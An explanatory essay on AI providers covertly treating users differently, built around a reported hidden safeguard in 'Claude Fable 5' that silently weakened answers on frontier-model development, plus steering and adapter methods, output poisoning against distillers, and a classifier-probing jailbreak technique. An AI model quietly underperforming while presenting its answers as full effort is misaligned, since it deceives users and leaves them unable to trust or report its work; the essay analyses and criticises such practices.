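# Covert differential treatment of users by AI providers, and how outsiders could audit it

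## How an AI provider can treat users differently without telling them

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to large language models that run on computers the companies control. Customers use a model through a chat app or through an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests and receive answers. Either way, the provider controls everything that happens between the request and the answer, and it can change any part of that at any time, for all its customers or for just one.

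Covert differential treatment means serving some users or requests worse than others, or just differently, without telling the people affected. They may get weaker answers, a cheaper model under the same name, slower service, or text designed to spoil a rival's training data. A provider might do this to prevent misuse or save money, and it can also happen by mistake. In each case customers have much the same difficulty, because they can query a model but cannot inspect its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour) or the machines that run it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this information asymmetry in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*

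Ines, a hypothetical doctoral student, trains small language models for a regional language. Her training job stalls whenever she spreads it over sixteen processors, so she pastes the script into a request and asks what is wrong.

### The path of a request

Before the model receives Ines's question, the provider already knows which account she uses, how she pays, where she connects from and how often she writes. These signals are enough to single out one person. According to OpenAI's developer page *Cybersecurity checks*, business customers can attach an identifier to each of their users, and OpenAI may suspend one such user's access to certain models after suspicious activity. If a customer supplies no identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation. Ines could therefore lose access to a model because of something a colleague did on the same university account, though she would get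 an error code. A provider that wanted to hide its suspicion could instead mark her account internally, and she would notice nothing at this stage.

The next step is a safeguard classifier, a program that reads requests or account activity and flags those the provider wants to treat differently. It may look at more than the user's question. Anthropic explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* that the checks for its Claude Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories. An old log file in Ines's attachment could therefore trigger the flag even if her question would not. She can't see the flag itself and can learn of it only from what the provider does next.

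The provider's software then picks a model. It could send Ines's request to a smaller one, or to a quantised copy of the one she chose (the same model with its numbers stored less precisely, which saves memory and money). The response usually includes a model name, but the provider's server writes it. Asking the model doesn't reliably reveal a substitution either. When Cai and colleagues asked several open models about their size or quantisation, fewer than 5% of attempts produced a correct answer. A single hidden instruction to claim another identity was often enough to mislead the questioner about the model's family too.

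Prompt modification means changing or adding to the text the model receives. Chat apps routinely add hidden instructions in a system prompt, a block of text with rules and background information placed ahead of the user's first message. Anthropic publishes system prompts for its apps, but according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, it publishes only one version for each current model and uses unpublished versions in other chats. Additions can also depend on what the user writes. In the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, reproduced in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the company tells the model that it may send reminders when a message triggers a classifier, and that it adds long-conversation reminders to the end of the user's own message. Anthropic also says there that it never uses these reminders to loosen the model's restrictions. The same channel could carry an instruction to keep answers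 about training pipelines general, which would give Ines a fluent reply without the useful part.

A provider can also intervene inside the model. Each layer of a language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. Some directions in this space of numbers correspond to recognisable ideas or habits. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) defines activation steering as adding a computed direction to the activations at chosen layers while the model runs, without retraining. If h is the list of activations at one layer, the server replaces it with h + αv, where v is the added direction, called the steering vector, and α sets the strength of the change. Researchers commonly compute v by taking the average activations for texts that show some behaviour and subtracting the average for texts that don't.

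In 2024, Anthropic demonstrated this publicly by turning up the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude 3 Sonnet. When people asked the model how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. That change was obvious, but a smaller α is much harder to notice. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) varied the strength of 29 directions between −20 and 20. Between −5 and 5 the model kept roughly its usual accuracy on general-knowledge questions, and beyond that range accuracy dropped sharply. Steering can therefore slant answers slightly or make the model useless, depending on its strength. It is also imprecise. Turning up a direction linked to awareness of gender bias raised the model's score for age bias by 13%. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), which tested three small open models, found that the standard way of building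 steering vectors pushes behaviour the wrong way on many inputs. A provider that steered Ines's answers towards vagueness might well leave some of them intact and damage others it didn't mean to change.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is the other way in. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. The efficient version freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, an adapter, which the server can switch on when wanted. In the widespread form called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a layer that used to compute Wx computes

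h = Wx + BAx

where x is the input to the layer, W is its original table of weights, and B and A are two thin tables that hold the adapter. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16, which means that B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, adds 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8%. Sixteen is a realistic figure: it is the median rank among the 7,051 public adapters surveyed by Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* Because adapters are so small, a server can keep thousands of them at hand and apply different ones to requests that it processes together, as *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes. Businesses use this to offer many specialised models cheaply. The same machinery would let a provider add the BAx term for Ines and leave it out for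 everybody else. She would see the usual model name and perhaps a slightly longer wait, since Kliukovkin notes that loading an adapter can delay the first word. Busy servers cause delays too.

In June 2026, Anthropic named these three methods (prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning) for a hidden safeguard in its model Claude Fable 5, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that within days the company promised visible notices instead.

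The model then writes its answer one word at a time. At each step it assigns probabilities to possible next words, and where several would do, a random number determines which one is used. This is called sampling, and a provider can alter it without any reader noticing. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes one such change, a different source of randomness that leaves a detectable statistical pattern in the text. Anthropic announced that change and applies it to everyone, but a provider could also raise the share of unlikely words or cut answers short for a single user. More importantly for Ines, the same question can produce different answers even when nobody has changed anything, so she can infer very little from one poor reply.

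An output filter may check the answer as it appears. It can stop the text halfway, withhold it, or in principle rewrite it. Ines would notice a broken-off answer at once, but she would have no original to compare with a rewritten one. Finally, the provider decides how fast the text arrives and how many requests she may send in an hour.

### Distillation and why providers forbid it

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, has given providers a particular motive to interfere with their models' answers. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of prompts, stores the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The strong model can also grade the weaker one's attempts. Laboratories routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distillation is called illicit when the strong model's provider forbids it.

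In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic objects that distillation lets a competitor acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. The commercial motive for this objection is clear. Anthropic also argues that the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against helping to build biological weapons, but it gives no measurements to support this argument.

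Illicit distillation is hard to recognise from a single request because each prompt can look like ordinary work. Anthropic instead looks for patterns, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt spread over hundreds of coordinated accounts, which is partly why the account signals matter.

Anthropic's terms also forbid using Claude to develop competing models, with or without distillation. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the company adds a safety concern, that it could speed up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards. Ines competes with nobody, but a stalled training job on sixteen processors looks a little like the work this rule is meant to stop. In its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic concedes that harmless machine learning work can trigger the relevant classifier. A legitimate request or user that a classifier flags is a false positive.

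### What Ines would see

If the classifier flags her, the most transparent response is a refusal. On Anthropic's API she would receive an empty answer, a marker that the model had refused, and the category "frontier_llm", which stands for help with competing models. Anthropic charges for refusals in this category and counts them against the customer's usage limits, so a false positive costs her a little money. But she knows she has been refused, and she can rephrase the question or ask it elsewhere.

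With a visible fallback, the provider sends the request to a weaker model and tells the user. In the Claude apps, Anthropic shows a notice, labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it, and keeps the conversation on that model until the user switches back. API customers get the refusal unless they opt in to fallback. Those who opt in can still miss that they are on the weaker model. After one fallback, Anthropic may send later turns of the conversation straight to that model for about an hour. The responses to those turns lack the handover marker, though they still name the model that served them. If Ines's software checks only for the marker, she will think she is back on the stronger model.

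A silent fallback is the same handover, except that the provider doesn't tell the user. Ines gets an honest attempt by a weaker model, labelled as the stronger one. It may or may not find the fault in her script. If it fails, she is likely to conclude that the problem is hard or that she explained it badly.

Silent degradation goes further, since the provider deliberately lowers the quality of the answer. The reply might suggest sensible steps, such as smaller batches and a software update, without mentioning that two of her processors are waiting for each other. She could lose a week as a result. The reply would look much like an ordinary mistake, which even capable models make.

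In output poisoning, the provider alters its answers so that a model trained on them learns less, or learns something wrong. Ines may notice nothing wrong when she reads an altered answer. But if she trains her own small model on a few thousand answers, the harm appears later, in that model, and she would have to trace it back through her data. How well such alterations work, and whether they can avoid making the answers worse for human readers, are empirical questions for later.

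Throttling means slowing or rationing the service. A provider can throttle Ines openly, with an error message that she has reached a limit, or covertly, by delaying her answers or making her requests fail now and then, as they do when the service is busy.

### Who, what, and with what notice

Treatment can depend on who the user is or on what the request says. OpenAI's programme, announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, gives stronger cybersecurity abilities to people and organisations it has reason to trust. Anthropic likewise reserves Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners; according to the *System Card*, it has the same weights as Fable 5 and fewer safeguards. Both companies disclose this differential treatment. A classifier that reacts to distributed training code, by contrast, would flag the same script from anybody. If Ines becomes suspicious, sending her question from a friend's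 account may expose treatment tied to her identity. But if the script itself is the trigger, both accounts will get the same bad answer, which may falsely reassure her.

The two triggers often work together, as in the search for distillation. Some differences depend on neither. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind tested its text watermark by applying it to a portion of Gemini traffic and comparing users' ratings. Companies routinely run such experiments, so a user who gets an unusual answer may simply be in a test group.

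Notice also comes at two levels. Policy-level notice is a public statement that a kind of request may be treated differently. Anthropic gave this kind of notice in February 2026, when it wrote that it was developing safeguards to make its models' outputs less useful for illicit distillation. Request-level notice tells the user, at the time, that their request was treated differently. If Ines had read only the policy, she would know that some people get altered answers but not whether her disappointing reply was one of them. For that reason, treatment with only policy-level notice still counts as covert here, although it is less secretive than treatment the provider never mentions. Much of the dispute between supporters and critics of hidden safeguards is about whether policy-level notice is enough.

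Cai and colleagues use the term model substitution for serving a customer a different model, or a cheaper version, than the one they asked for, and they point out that it can happen without any intent to deceive. A provider under heavy load might reroute requests to another variant with spare capacity. A faulty setting could do the same to one group of customers. An accident and a deliberate downgrade may look identical to Ines, so evidence that she got worse service does not show that anyone intended it. False positives are easy to mistake for accidents, but when a classifier wrongly identifies her as a competitor and the provider weakens her answer, the weakening is deliberate.

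Limits trained into a model for everyone are not differential treatment. If a provider trains a model to decline questions about nerve agents, or trains it badly on processor communication, every customer gets the same model with the same gap. Customers may have good reason to complain, and the provider may have hidden the limit from them, but it has not given anyone a different service. The distinction is less clear for safeguards triggered by content, since a classifier also reacts the same way to everyone who sends the same words. But with a trained limit, Ines's question goes through the same model and settings as her neighbour's question about soup, whereas with a hidden safeguard, the provider changes the model or its settings when her question arrives and still presents the result as its normal service.

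## What providers are known to have done

The best-documented case is the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Readers learned of the safeguard from Anthropic's own description in the system card, a technical document it publishes with each major model, rather than through testing. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a company could easily do the same thing without announcing it, since the weakened answers would be hard to detect. A rival that used the same methods and kept quiet would have attracted no criticism, so the fame of this case is poor evidence that Anthropic behaves worse than others.

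### The announcement

Fable 5 was the first model available to everyone from Anthropic's Mythos class, a tier above its Opus models. Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would instead answer some requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. Anthropic promised to inform users every time, and put the share of sessions affected at less than 5%. It also acknowledged that it had tuned these safeguards cautiously and that they would catch harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after the launch.

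The post left out a fourth safeguard, which Anthropic described on page 13 of the 319-page system card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted the passage at length after another reader, Jonathon Ready, drew attention to it. Anthropic wrote that it would limit the model's effectiveness for requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most capable large language models. Its three examples were building pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and largest stage of a model's training), distributed training infrastructure (which spreads training over many processors), and designing specialised chips for machine learning. Ines's stalled job fits the second example by subject, but at sixteen processors it was much smaller than frontier work.

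The passage said that users would see the intervention in the other three areas but not in this one. Here, Anthropic would weaken Fable 5's answer through "methods such as" prompt modification, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, rather than pass the request to a different model. The wording allowed for other methods, and Anthropic did not specify which it would use for which requests. It also did not explain whether the classifier used only the content of a request or also information about the account that sent it.

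*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the rest of the passage. Anthropic expected the interventions to change little about the model's behaviour except to make it less effective at developing frontier models, and said that "Claude will still respond helpfully to user requests." This is silent degradation, though the passage did not specify how much worse the answers would be. When Fable 5 visibly falls back to Opus 4.8, users can estimate how much performance they lose, because Anthropic published test scores for both models. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult tasks from real software projects, Fable 5 solved 80% and Opus 4.8 solved 69.2%. Nobody outside the company had a comparable figure for a silently weakened Fable 5.

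Anthropic presented the restriction partly as a way to enforce its terms of service, since a technical barrier might stop customers who are willing to break them. Its other reason was the risk of speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, though it said in the same passage, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, that it was uncertain how severe that risk was. According to thezvi, Anthropic later clarified that its main targets were foreign adversaries, against whom terms of service and account bans achieve very little.

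thezvi also noticed a tension within the card. Anthropic judged there that the underlying model was not close to replacing its own researchers and had not doubled the pace of its AI progress, yet it considered the same model too helpful to give to rivals without restrictions. The two judgments are compatible, since a model can give a competitor valuable help long before it doubles anybody's pace of research. But the bar for restricting rivals was clearly much lower than the bar for declaring the model dangerous in Anthropic's own hands.

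### How many users it would have affected

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The passage did not define "traffic", but if it means requests, the safeguard would affect about three in every ten thousand.

These percentages could still mean a large effect on the organisations concerned, though the effect on most customers was negligible. If, to use invented numbers, Anthropic serves 100,000 organisations that together send 100 million requests, the safeguard would weaken about 30,000 answers, most of them for fewer than 100 organisations. If those organisations use the model about as much as the average customer, they send a total of around 100,000 requests, and the safeguard would weaken up to 30% of their answers. If they use it thirty times as much, the share falls to about 1%. Anthropic's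 two figures are consistent with either case.

The 0.03% was also a forecast, which Anthropic published on the day customers first got the model. It estimated how often the safeguard would act, without separating the competitors Anthropic had in mind from people like Ines. Nobody outside Anthropic could check it. thezvi saw many confident claims on Twitter that the true rate must be a lot higher, but the people making them had no more access to the data than other outsiders. The hidden safeguard was also not necessarily over a hundred times rarer than the visible ones, because the "less than 5%" given for those counts sessions, and a single session can contain many requests.

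### Which safeguard was hidden

Some news reports confused the hidden safeguard with the visible ones. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Apologizes For One of the Guardrails on Its Fable 5 Model* described the hidden one as a barrier to using Fable 5 to train other AI models, which sounds like distillation. But Anthropic listed distillation among the visible safeguards, in a sentence that Gizmodo quoted. A distiller trains a model on Fable 5's answers, which may be about cooking or contract law, whereas someone who asks Fable 5 to debug a training pipeline may never train a model on its answers.

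Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* contains two other errors. It says Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model, but Anthropic had written that it would not switch models, and rerouting came only with the later, visible version. The article also says the documentation did not disclose the restriction, but the system card, which is part of the documentation, did.

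| Subject of the flagged request | At launch on 9 June | Did Anthropic tell the user at the time? | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Yes | Unchanged |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 answers | Yes | Unchanged |
| Distillation | Opus 4.8 answers | Yes | Unchanged |
| Frontier LLM development | Fable 5 gives a weakened answer | No | Opus 4.8 answers, and Anthropic tells the user |

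The table describes Anthropic's chat apps; API customers get refusals by default.

The error about disclosure reflects a fair complaint. Anthropic did give policy-level notice, but in a place where few customers would look. In the launch post, it introduced its list with the words "the areas covered by the classifiers" and promised that users would learn of every fallback. A customer who read only that post would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic treated no request covertly. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* calls the omission "quite misleading", which seems right whatever one thinks of the safeguard.

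### The reaction

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that criticism began within hours of the release. It came from longtime critics of Anthropic's closed approach and from safety researchers who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on open-weight models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote of "secret sabotage" and thought the policy had strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, joked bitterly about a model that goes "a bit dumb" when a cancer or Alzheimer's researcher gets to the AI part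 of the work.

Neyshabur's example goes beyond the system card, which named building frontier language models but not medical research that uses AI. However, nobody outside Anthropic knew exactly which work would trigger the classifier. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* relays the worries of researchers who could not tell whether their own safety work would.

The post also separates two complaints that most of the angry messages combined: that Anthropic withheld its best capabilities from AI research, and that it did so silently. People who objected to the secrecy disagreed about whether the restriction itself was justified. thezvi thought Anthropic could legitimately keep rivals from building on its model, but called hiding the restriction a serious mistake. Willison found even the safety justification "pretty science-fiction".

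Some prominent users commented on other aspects of the release. Goldman quotes Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, on how far Fable 5 outperformed other public models. She also quotes Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, calling the release exciting and its safeguards slightly "trigger-happy". She quotes neither of them defending the hidden safeguard. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, no Anthropic employee seems to have publicly defended it in the first day.

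### The reversal

Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday, 10 June, according to Understanding AI. It told Wired that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. In a longer statement for developers, reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, it said that flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8, that users would see this every time, and that API customers would get a reason for the refusal. Anthropic explained that it had chosen a hidden safeguard because outsiders can probe a visible one, which therefore takes longer to make robust.

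Anthropic kept the restriction, though Willison would have preferred it to drop the whole category. The company acknowledged at once that, to keep the now-visible safeguard hard to evade, it would have to flag more harmless requests while it improved its classifiers. It asked users to report mistakes through a command in its coding tool, a thumbs-down on the notice or an appeal form for API requests. Users can report a mistaken flag only if they know about it. Under the hidden version, Ines could have reported only a disappointing answer.

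A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* soon encountered the new version when Anthropic's software switched them to Opus 4.8 during an analysis of some doubtful mathematics in a machine learning paper. The commenter wrote that the work was good and that they would not have known about the switch without the notice.

The hidden safeguard cannot have been in use for much more than three days. Anthropic promised developers the change "starting this week" and recorded an update to the safeguard under 11 June in the system card's changelog. On 12 June it suspended all access to Fable 5 after an export control directive from the US government. By 24 July, when it released Claude Opus 5, Anthropic was again describing Fable 5 as its most capable model for general use.

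In its statement to developers, Anthropic did not offer to tell customers which of their answers it had weakened in the meantime. It presumably had the records to do so, since it required all traffic on the model to be retained for 30 days. Anthropic estimated that few customers were affected, but anyone who had spent those days debugging a training pipeline with Fable 5 still could not tell which advice to distrust.

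thezvi gave the speed of the reversal an A+ and the explanation a B−, for owning too little of the error. Lambert had asked on launch day why Anthropic did not simply use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, which is what it then did. In a note that he added to his Interconnects article on 11 June, he credited the company for moving quickly and wrote that this did not fully repair the broken trust.

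### The revised system card

The version of the card dated 11 June no longer contains the original passage, so readers have to find the three methods and the 0.03% estimate in quotations by others. Anthropic did record the replacement in its changelog, where it noted that an earlier version described the initial safeguard and listed each edit.

In Section 1.5 of the new card, Anthropic lists LLM development with the other three areas and describes what happens in each product when any of the four classifiers triggers. Most of this matches the visible fallback that Ines would see. There are also some Claude interfaces where the fallback is automatic and customers cannot change the setting, but the software produces a record each time. The examples of forbidden work are the same as before, but Anthropic changed one reassurance. At launch it wrote that the safeguard would not affect the vast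 majority of coding work, whereas it now wrote that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research. The new claim is stronger, because training code makes up a far larger part of AI research than of coding in general. Anthropic gave no number to support it and had just warned users to expect more false positives.

Anthropic also made two smaller edits to the section of the card that assesses the risk of a Claude model undermining research at other AI developers without being asked to. It removed, as no longer relevant, a footnote about the alignment of models running the hidden safeguard, meaning how far their behaviour still matched what people intend. It also deleted the word "further" to make clear that the LLM-development safeguard was "no longer different in nature" from the others, which implies that Anthropic had seen the hidden version as different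 in kind. From outside, a model that quietly underperforms for certain developers because its maker told it to looks much like one that does so without being asked.

### Effects on the model itself

Section 7.6 of the card covers model welfare, which Anthropic reports on with each major release without claiming to know whether its models experience anything. Anthropic kept this section's account of the hidden safeguard when it removed the others, and labelled it as referring to the earlier version. Only this section of the revised card describes what the interventions did when Anthropic tried them.

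Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in deployed copies of Claude Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's weights, and these copies showed what Anthropic calls apparent distress. The company compares the behaviour to "answer thrashing", a problem it had documented in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The section does not specify who was using these copies or for what.

Anthropic then began to measure distress as it developed the safeguard. It looked for signs of distress in the model's writing and used probes, small programs that check a model's activations for patterns associated with a particular state. With the launched version of the safeguard, the model showed no more apparent distress than without it. Anthropic published no figures for either version, so outsiders must rely on its account of the improvement.

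The failed prototypes show, from a provider's own development work, how much unintended damage such interventions can do. A user might well have noticed something wrong with such a model. The launched version presumably had fewer such problems, which would make the intervention harder to notice, although the absence of measured distress does not prove that its answers read normally.

Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them, partly by hand and partly with automated questions. Mythos 5 raised concerns about the development of the safeguards. Anthropic says it resolved the central ones before the launch, but the section does not list them. The model preferred the later, visible fallback to the hidden version. It still expressed some concerns about the visible version, and Anthropic does not expect to resolve them fully.

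It is hard to know how much weight these answers deserve. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 is unusually sceptical of its own statements about itself and repeatedly asks the company to check them against evidence of its internal states. Its answers about a planned safeguard also depend on how the documents describe that safeguard. Most human critics also wanted a visible fallback, but the model's preference for one is not independent evidence that they were right.

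### Later models and an earlier complaint

Anthropic's later system cards describe safeguards that block requests, and those descriptions don't suggest that the model would deliberately answer them badly. According to the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, the cybersecurity safeguard uses a probe that reads the model's activations on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which determines whether to block the conversation. Anthropic offers exemptions to verified security professionals. The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 also describes safeguards that "block" certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic acknowledges in it that these safeguards will still stop some harmless uses, though with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

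These descriptions fit the policy that Anthropic adopted in June, but they are weaker than a promise. A company can explain how it blocks cybersecurity requests and still make hidden changes in another area, and Anthropic's June apology referred to one safeguard in one model. The "frontier_llm" category in its developer guide is more direct evidence that Anthropic now openly refuses requests about building competing models.

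Goldman reports that earlier in 2026, before the June episode, Anthropic changed Claude Code, its programming tool, without telling users, and many developers complained that it had become worse. They noticed a decline before they had an explanation, the reverse of what happened with Fable 5. The two cases also differ in who was affected. Goldman's brief account gives no indication that Anthropic singled out particular developers or kinds of request, and an unannounced change for every user is not differential treatment.

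## The case for secret countermeasures

Anthropic dropped its hidden safeguard within days and never defended it at length, so anyone who wants the best case for secrecy has to piece it together. Part of it is in the company's short June statement and in what it had published in February. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds to it by trying to justify the policy before criticising it. People who fight hackers, game cheaters and web crawlers supply the rest, since they have often found it more useful to mislead an opponent than to block one.

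### What a visible block teaches an attacker

If a provider announces every block, an attacker seeking forbidden help can keep changing the wording until the notice stops appearing. Each attempt gives a clear yes or no, which makes the search efficient. Suppose one wording triggers the block, another doesn't, and about a thousand small steps separate them. If the block begins at a single point along the way, the attacker can find it in ten attempts, because each one rules out half of the remaining steps.

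Researchers have automated this kind of search. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gives the example of boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK's AI Security Institute. (A jailbreak is a wording that gets past a model's safeguards.) The method rewrites a prompt repeatedly, using whether the classifier flags each version to guide the next. It can find jailbreaks that each get many different requests past Anthropic's classifiers.

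When a provider degrades answers silently, the attacker has to judge whether an answer was worse than it should have been. Suppose a model normally fails 20% of a certain kind of programming task, and 30% when the provider weakens it. The attacker can learn almost nothing from a single failure. They would need to grade answers to about 150 tasks to tell which version is answering, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing a real change. They would have to repeat this for each new wording they tried. They would also need to know the normal failure rate, which is difficult for someone who has never had the full model's help with this kind of work.

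The same arithmetic limits how much a provider can weaken its answers in secret. If the failure rate jumped from 20% to 80%, half a dozen tasks would be enough to expose the change. To stay hidden, the provider has to make a smaller change, so a rival still gets most of the help it asked for.

A footnote in the post raises the question of why Anthropic used visible blocks for biology and cybersecurity, where a jailbreak could do more damage, if secret countermeasures are harder to get around. Anthropic may have chosen visible blocks there because it had already run blocking classifiers for biological and chemical weapons on its recent models and could build on them, while a classifier for frontier AI development was new.

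### Narrower targets

Anthropic's own argument starts from the same concern about probing. In its statement to developers, which Willison reproduces, it said that invisible safeguards "can be targeted more narrowly", which had allowed it to ship quickly and with very few false positives. It didn't explain why, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A provider that expects people to probe its classifier must also flag the disguised requests they are likely to try. This requires a wide margin around the forbidden topic, and harmless requests like Ines's script for sixteen processors would fall inside it. If attackers can't tell which requests are flagged, the provider can flag a narrower set, say jobs on thousands of processors, and leave Ines alone.

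After the reversal, the visible version came with a warning of more false positives, which fits this account. But that version was ready within days of the launch, so secrecy seems to have saved Anthropic very little time. Its main benefit, if any, was a lower rate of mistakes.

Fewer mistakes don't necessarily mean less harm, either. Suppose Ines loses ten minutes to a visible false positive, because she sees the notice and asks elsewhere, but loses two working days to a hidden one, because she follows poor advice. A hidden safeguard would then have to make nearly a hundred times fewer mistakes than a visible one to do less harm overall. Anthropic's statement includes no figures for either version.

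### Why bans are not enough

Closing the accounts of people who break the rules, the obvious alternative to secret countermeasures, doesn't get Anthropic very far against illicit distillation, as the company explained in February 2026. It attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could plausibly reach, so many of these accounts may have looked ordinary on their own.

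Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies used proxy services, which resell access through networks of false accounts and spread the traffic over Anthropic's API and other firms' cloud platforms. When Anthropic bans one account, the service replaces it with another. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. Closing 500 of those accounts would have removed about 2.5% of the network's capacity until the operator opened 500 more, and would have shown the operator which accounts had looked suspicious.

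Distillers can also adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. It would presumably have reacted to a wave of bans about as fast.

Secret countermeasures target a distiller's training data, which is harder to replace than a false account. False accounts are cheap, but a large dataset takes time and money to collect, and training on spoiled data wastes more of both. A distiller who doesn't know which accounts the provider has flagged must either throw away good data or risk training on bad data. The safeguards Anthropic announced in February are meant to hinder distillers "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers".

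Google had made a similar announcement eleven days earlier. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the company's measures against distillation include "real-time proactive defenses that can degrade student model performance", where the student is the model being trained. Google described one campaign of over 100,000 prompts intended to make its Gemini models reveal their full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. It did not say how the defences work or whether it tells users when their answers are affected.

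Anthropic's figures come from Anthropic itself, and in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert wrote that its claims about distillation lacked the facts and context to be fully believable. He also had little sympathy for the American companies if the Chinese ones were just paying for ordinary answers. There are also alternatives to secret countermeasures when bans fail. Anthropic has tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says fraudsters exploit most often. Ines would probably rather show her student card than receive altered answers.

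### What rule-breakers can expect

Some critics of the hidden safeguard, including thezvi, accept that Anthropic may refuse to help its competitors, and Lambert wrote that everything it was doing was within its rights. A defender of secrecy can argue further that customers get access to a model by accepting the provider's terms, so those who break the terms can't complain about losing that access. The defender can also argue that someone who has opened a thousand accounts under false names has little standing to demand honesty from the provider.

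This argument is persuasive for the proxy networks but much less so as a general rule. The right to turn a customer away does not obviously include the right to charge them for a worse product that they believe is the real one. The terms are also very broad. Anthropic's consumer terms, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, forbid using Claude to develop competing products, including to train "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Read literally, that covers Ines's small language model and the open model that a commenter on the post admits to fine-tuning with the help of Claude Code. If everyone who trains a model has forfeited full service, the argument also applies to people who have done nothing wrong.

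### Slowing down less careful developers

Anthropic's aim of not speeding up developers with weaker safeguards goes back to its February 2026 Risk Report. The company named distillation as one way it might speed them up, along with leaks and the investment its commercial success attracts to the whole field. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives an example. A model distilled for programming may keep strong coding abilities, which are useful for cyberattacks, but learn little or nothing of the original's safety training.

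If a provider wants to slow other developers to gain time for safety work, it has a reason for secrecy that a purely commercial aim might not provide. A developer who gets mediocre advice may blame the difficulty of the problem and lose weeks, whereas after a refusal they can turn to another model the same afternoon.

Slowing other developers down may not make the world safer, and Anthropic admits in the Risk Report that the overall effect of faster AI development isn't obvious. Faster development leaves less time for safety research and regulation. But it may preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, and it may bring about advanced AI before computer hardware becomes so plentiful that progress would be even more sudden. Preserving that lead is a reason to hinder a laboratory in an authoritarian state, but hardly a reason to hinder one in Paris or Seattle. Anthropic also described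 the Fable 5 safeguard as targeting requests by their subject, with no exception for developers whose safeguards are as good as Anthropic's.

### Decoys, mazes and game cheaters

Defenders of secrecy can also point out that other industries have deceived their opponents for years with little public objection. In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy that honest people have no reason to touch, so anyone who touches it becomes a suspect. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) traces honeypots to 1986 and describes a modern version for AI crawlers, programs that collect text from websites to train models. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for websites, had found that blocking a crawler "can alert the attacker that you are on to them". Websites can instead show suspected crawlers hidden links to a maze of AI-written pages. A crawler that follows the links wastes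 its time and confirms that it is a bot, because human visitors never see the links.

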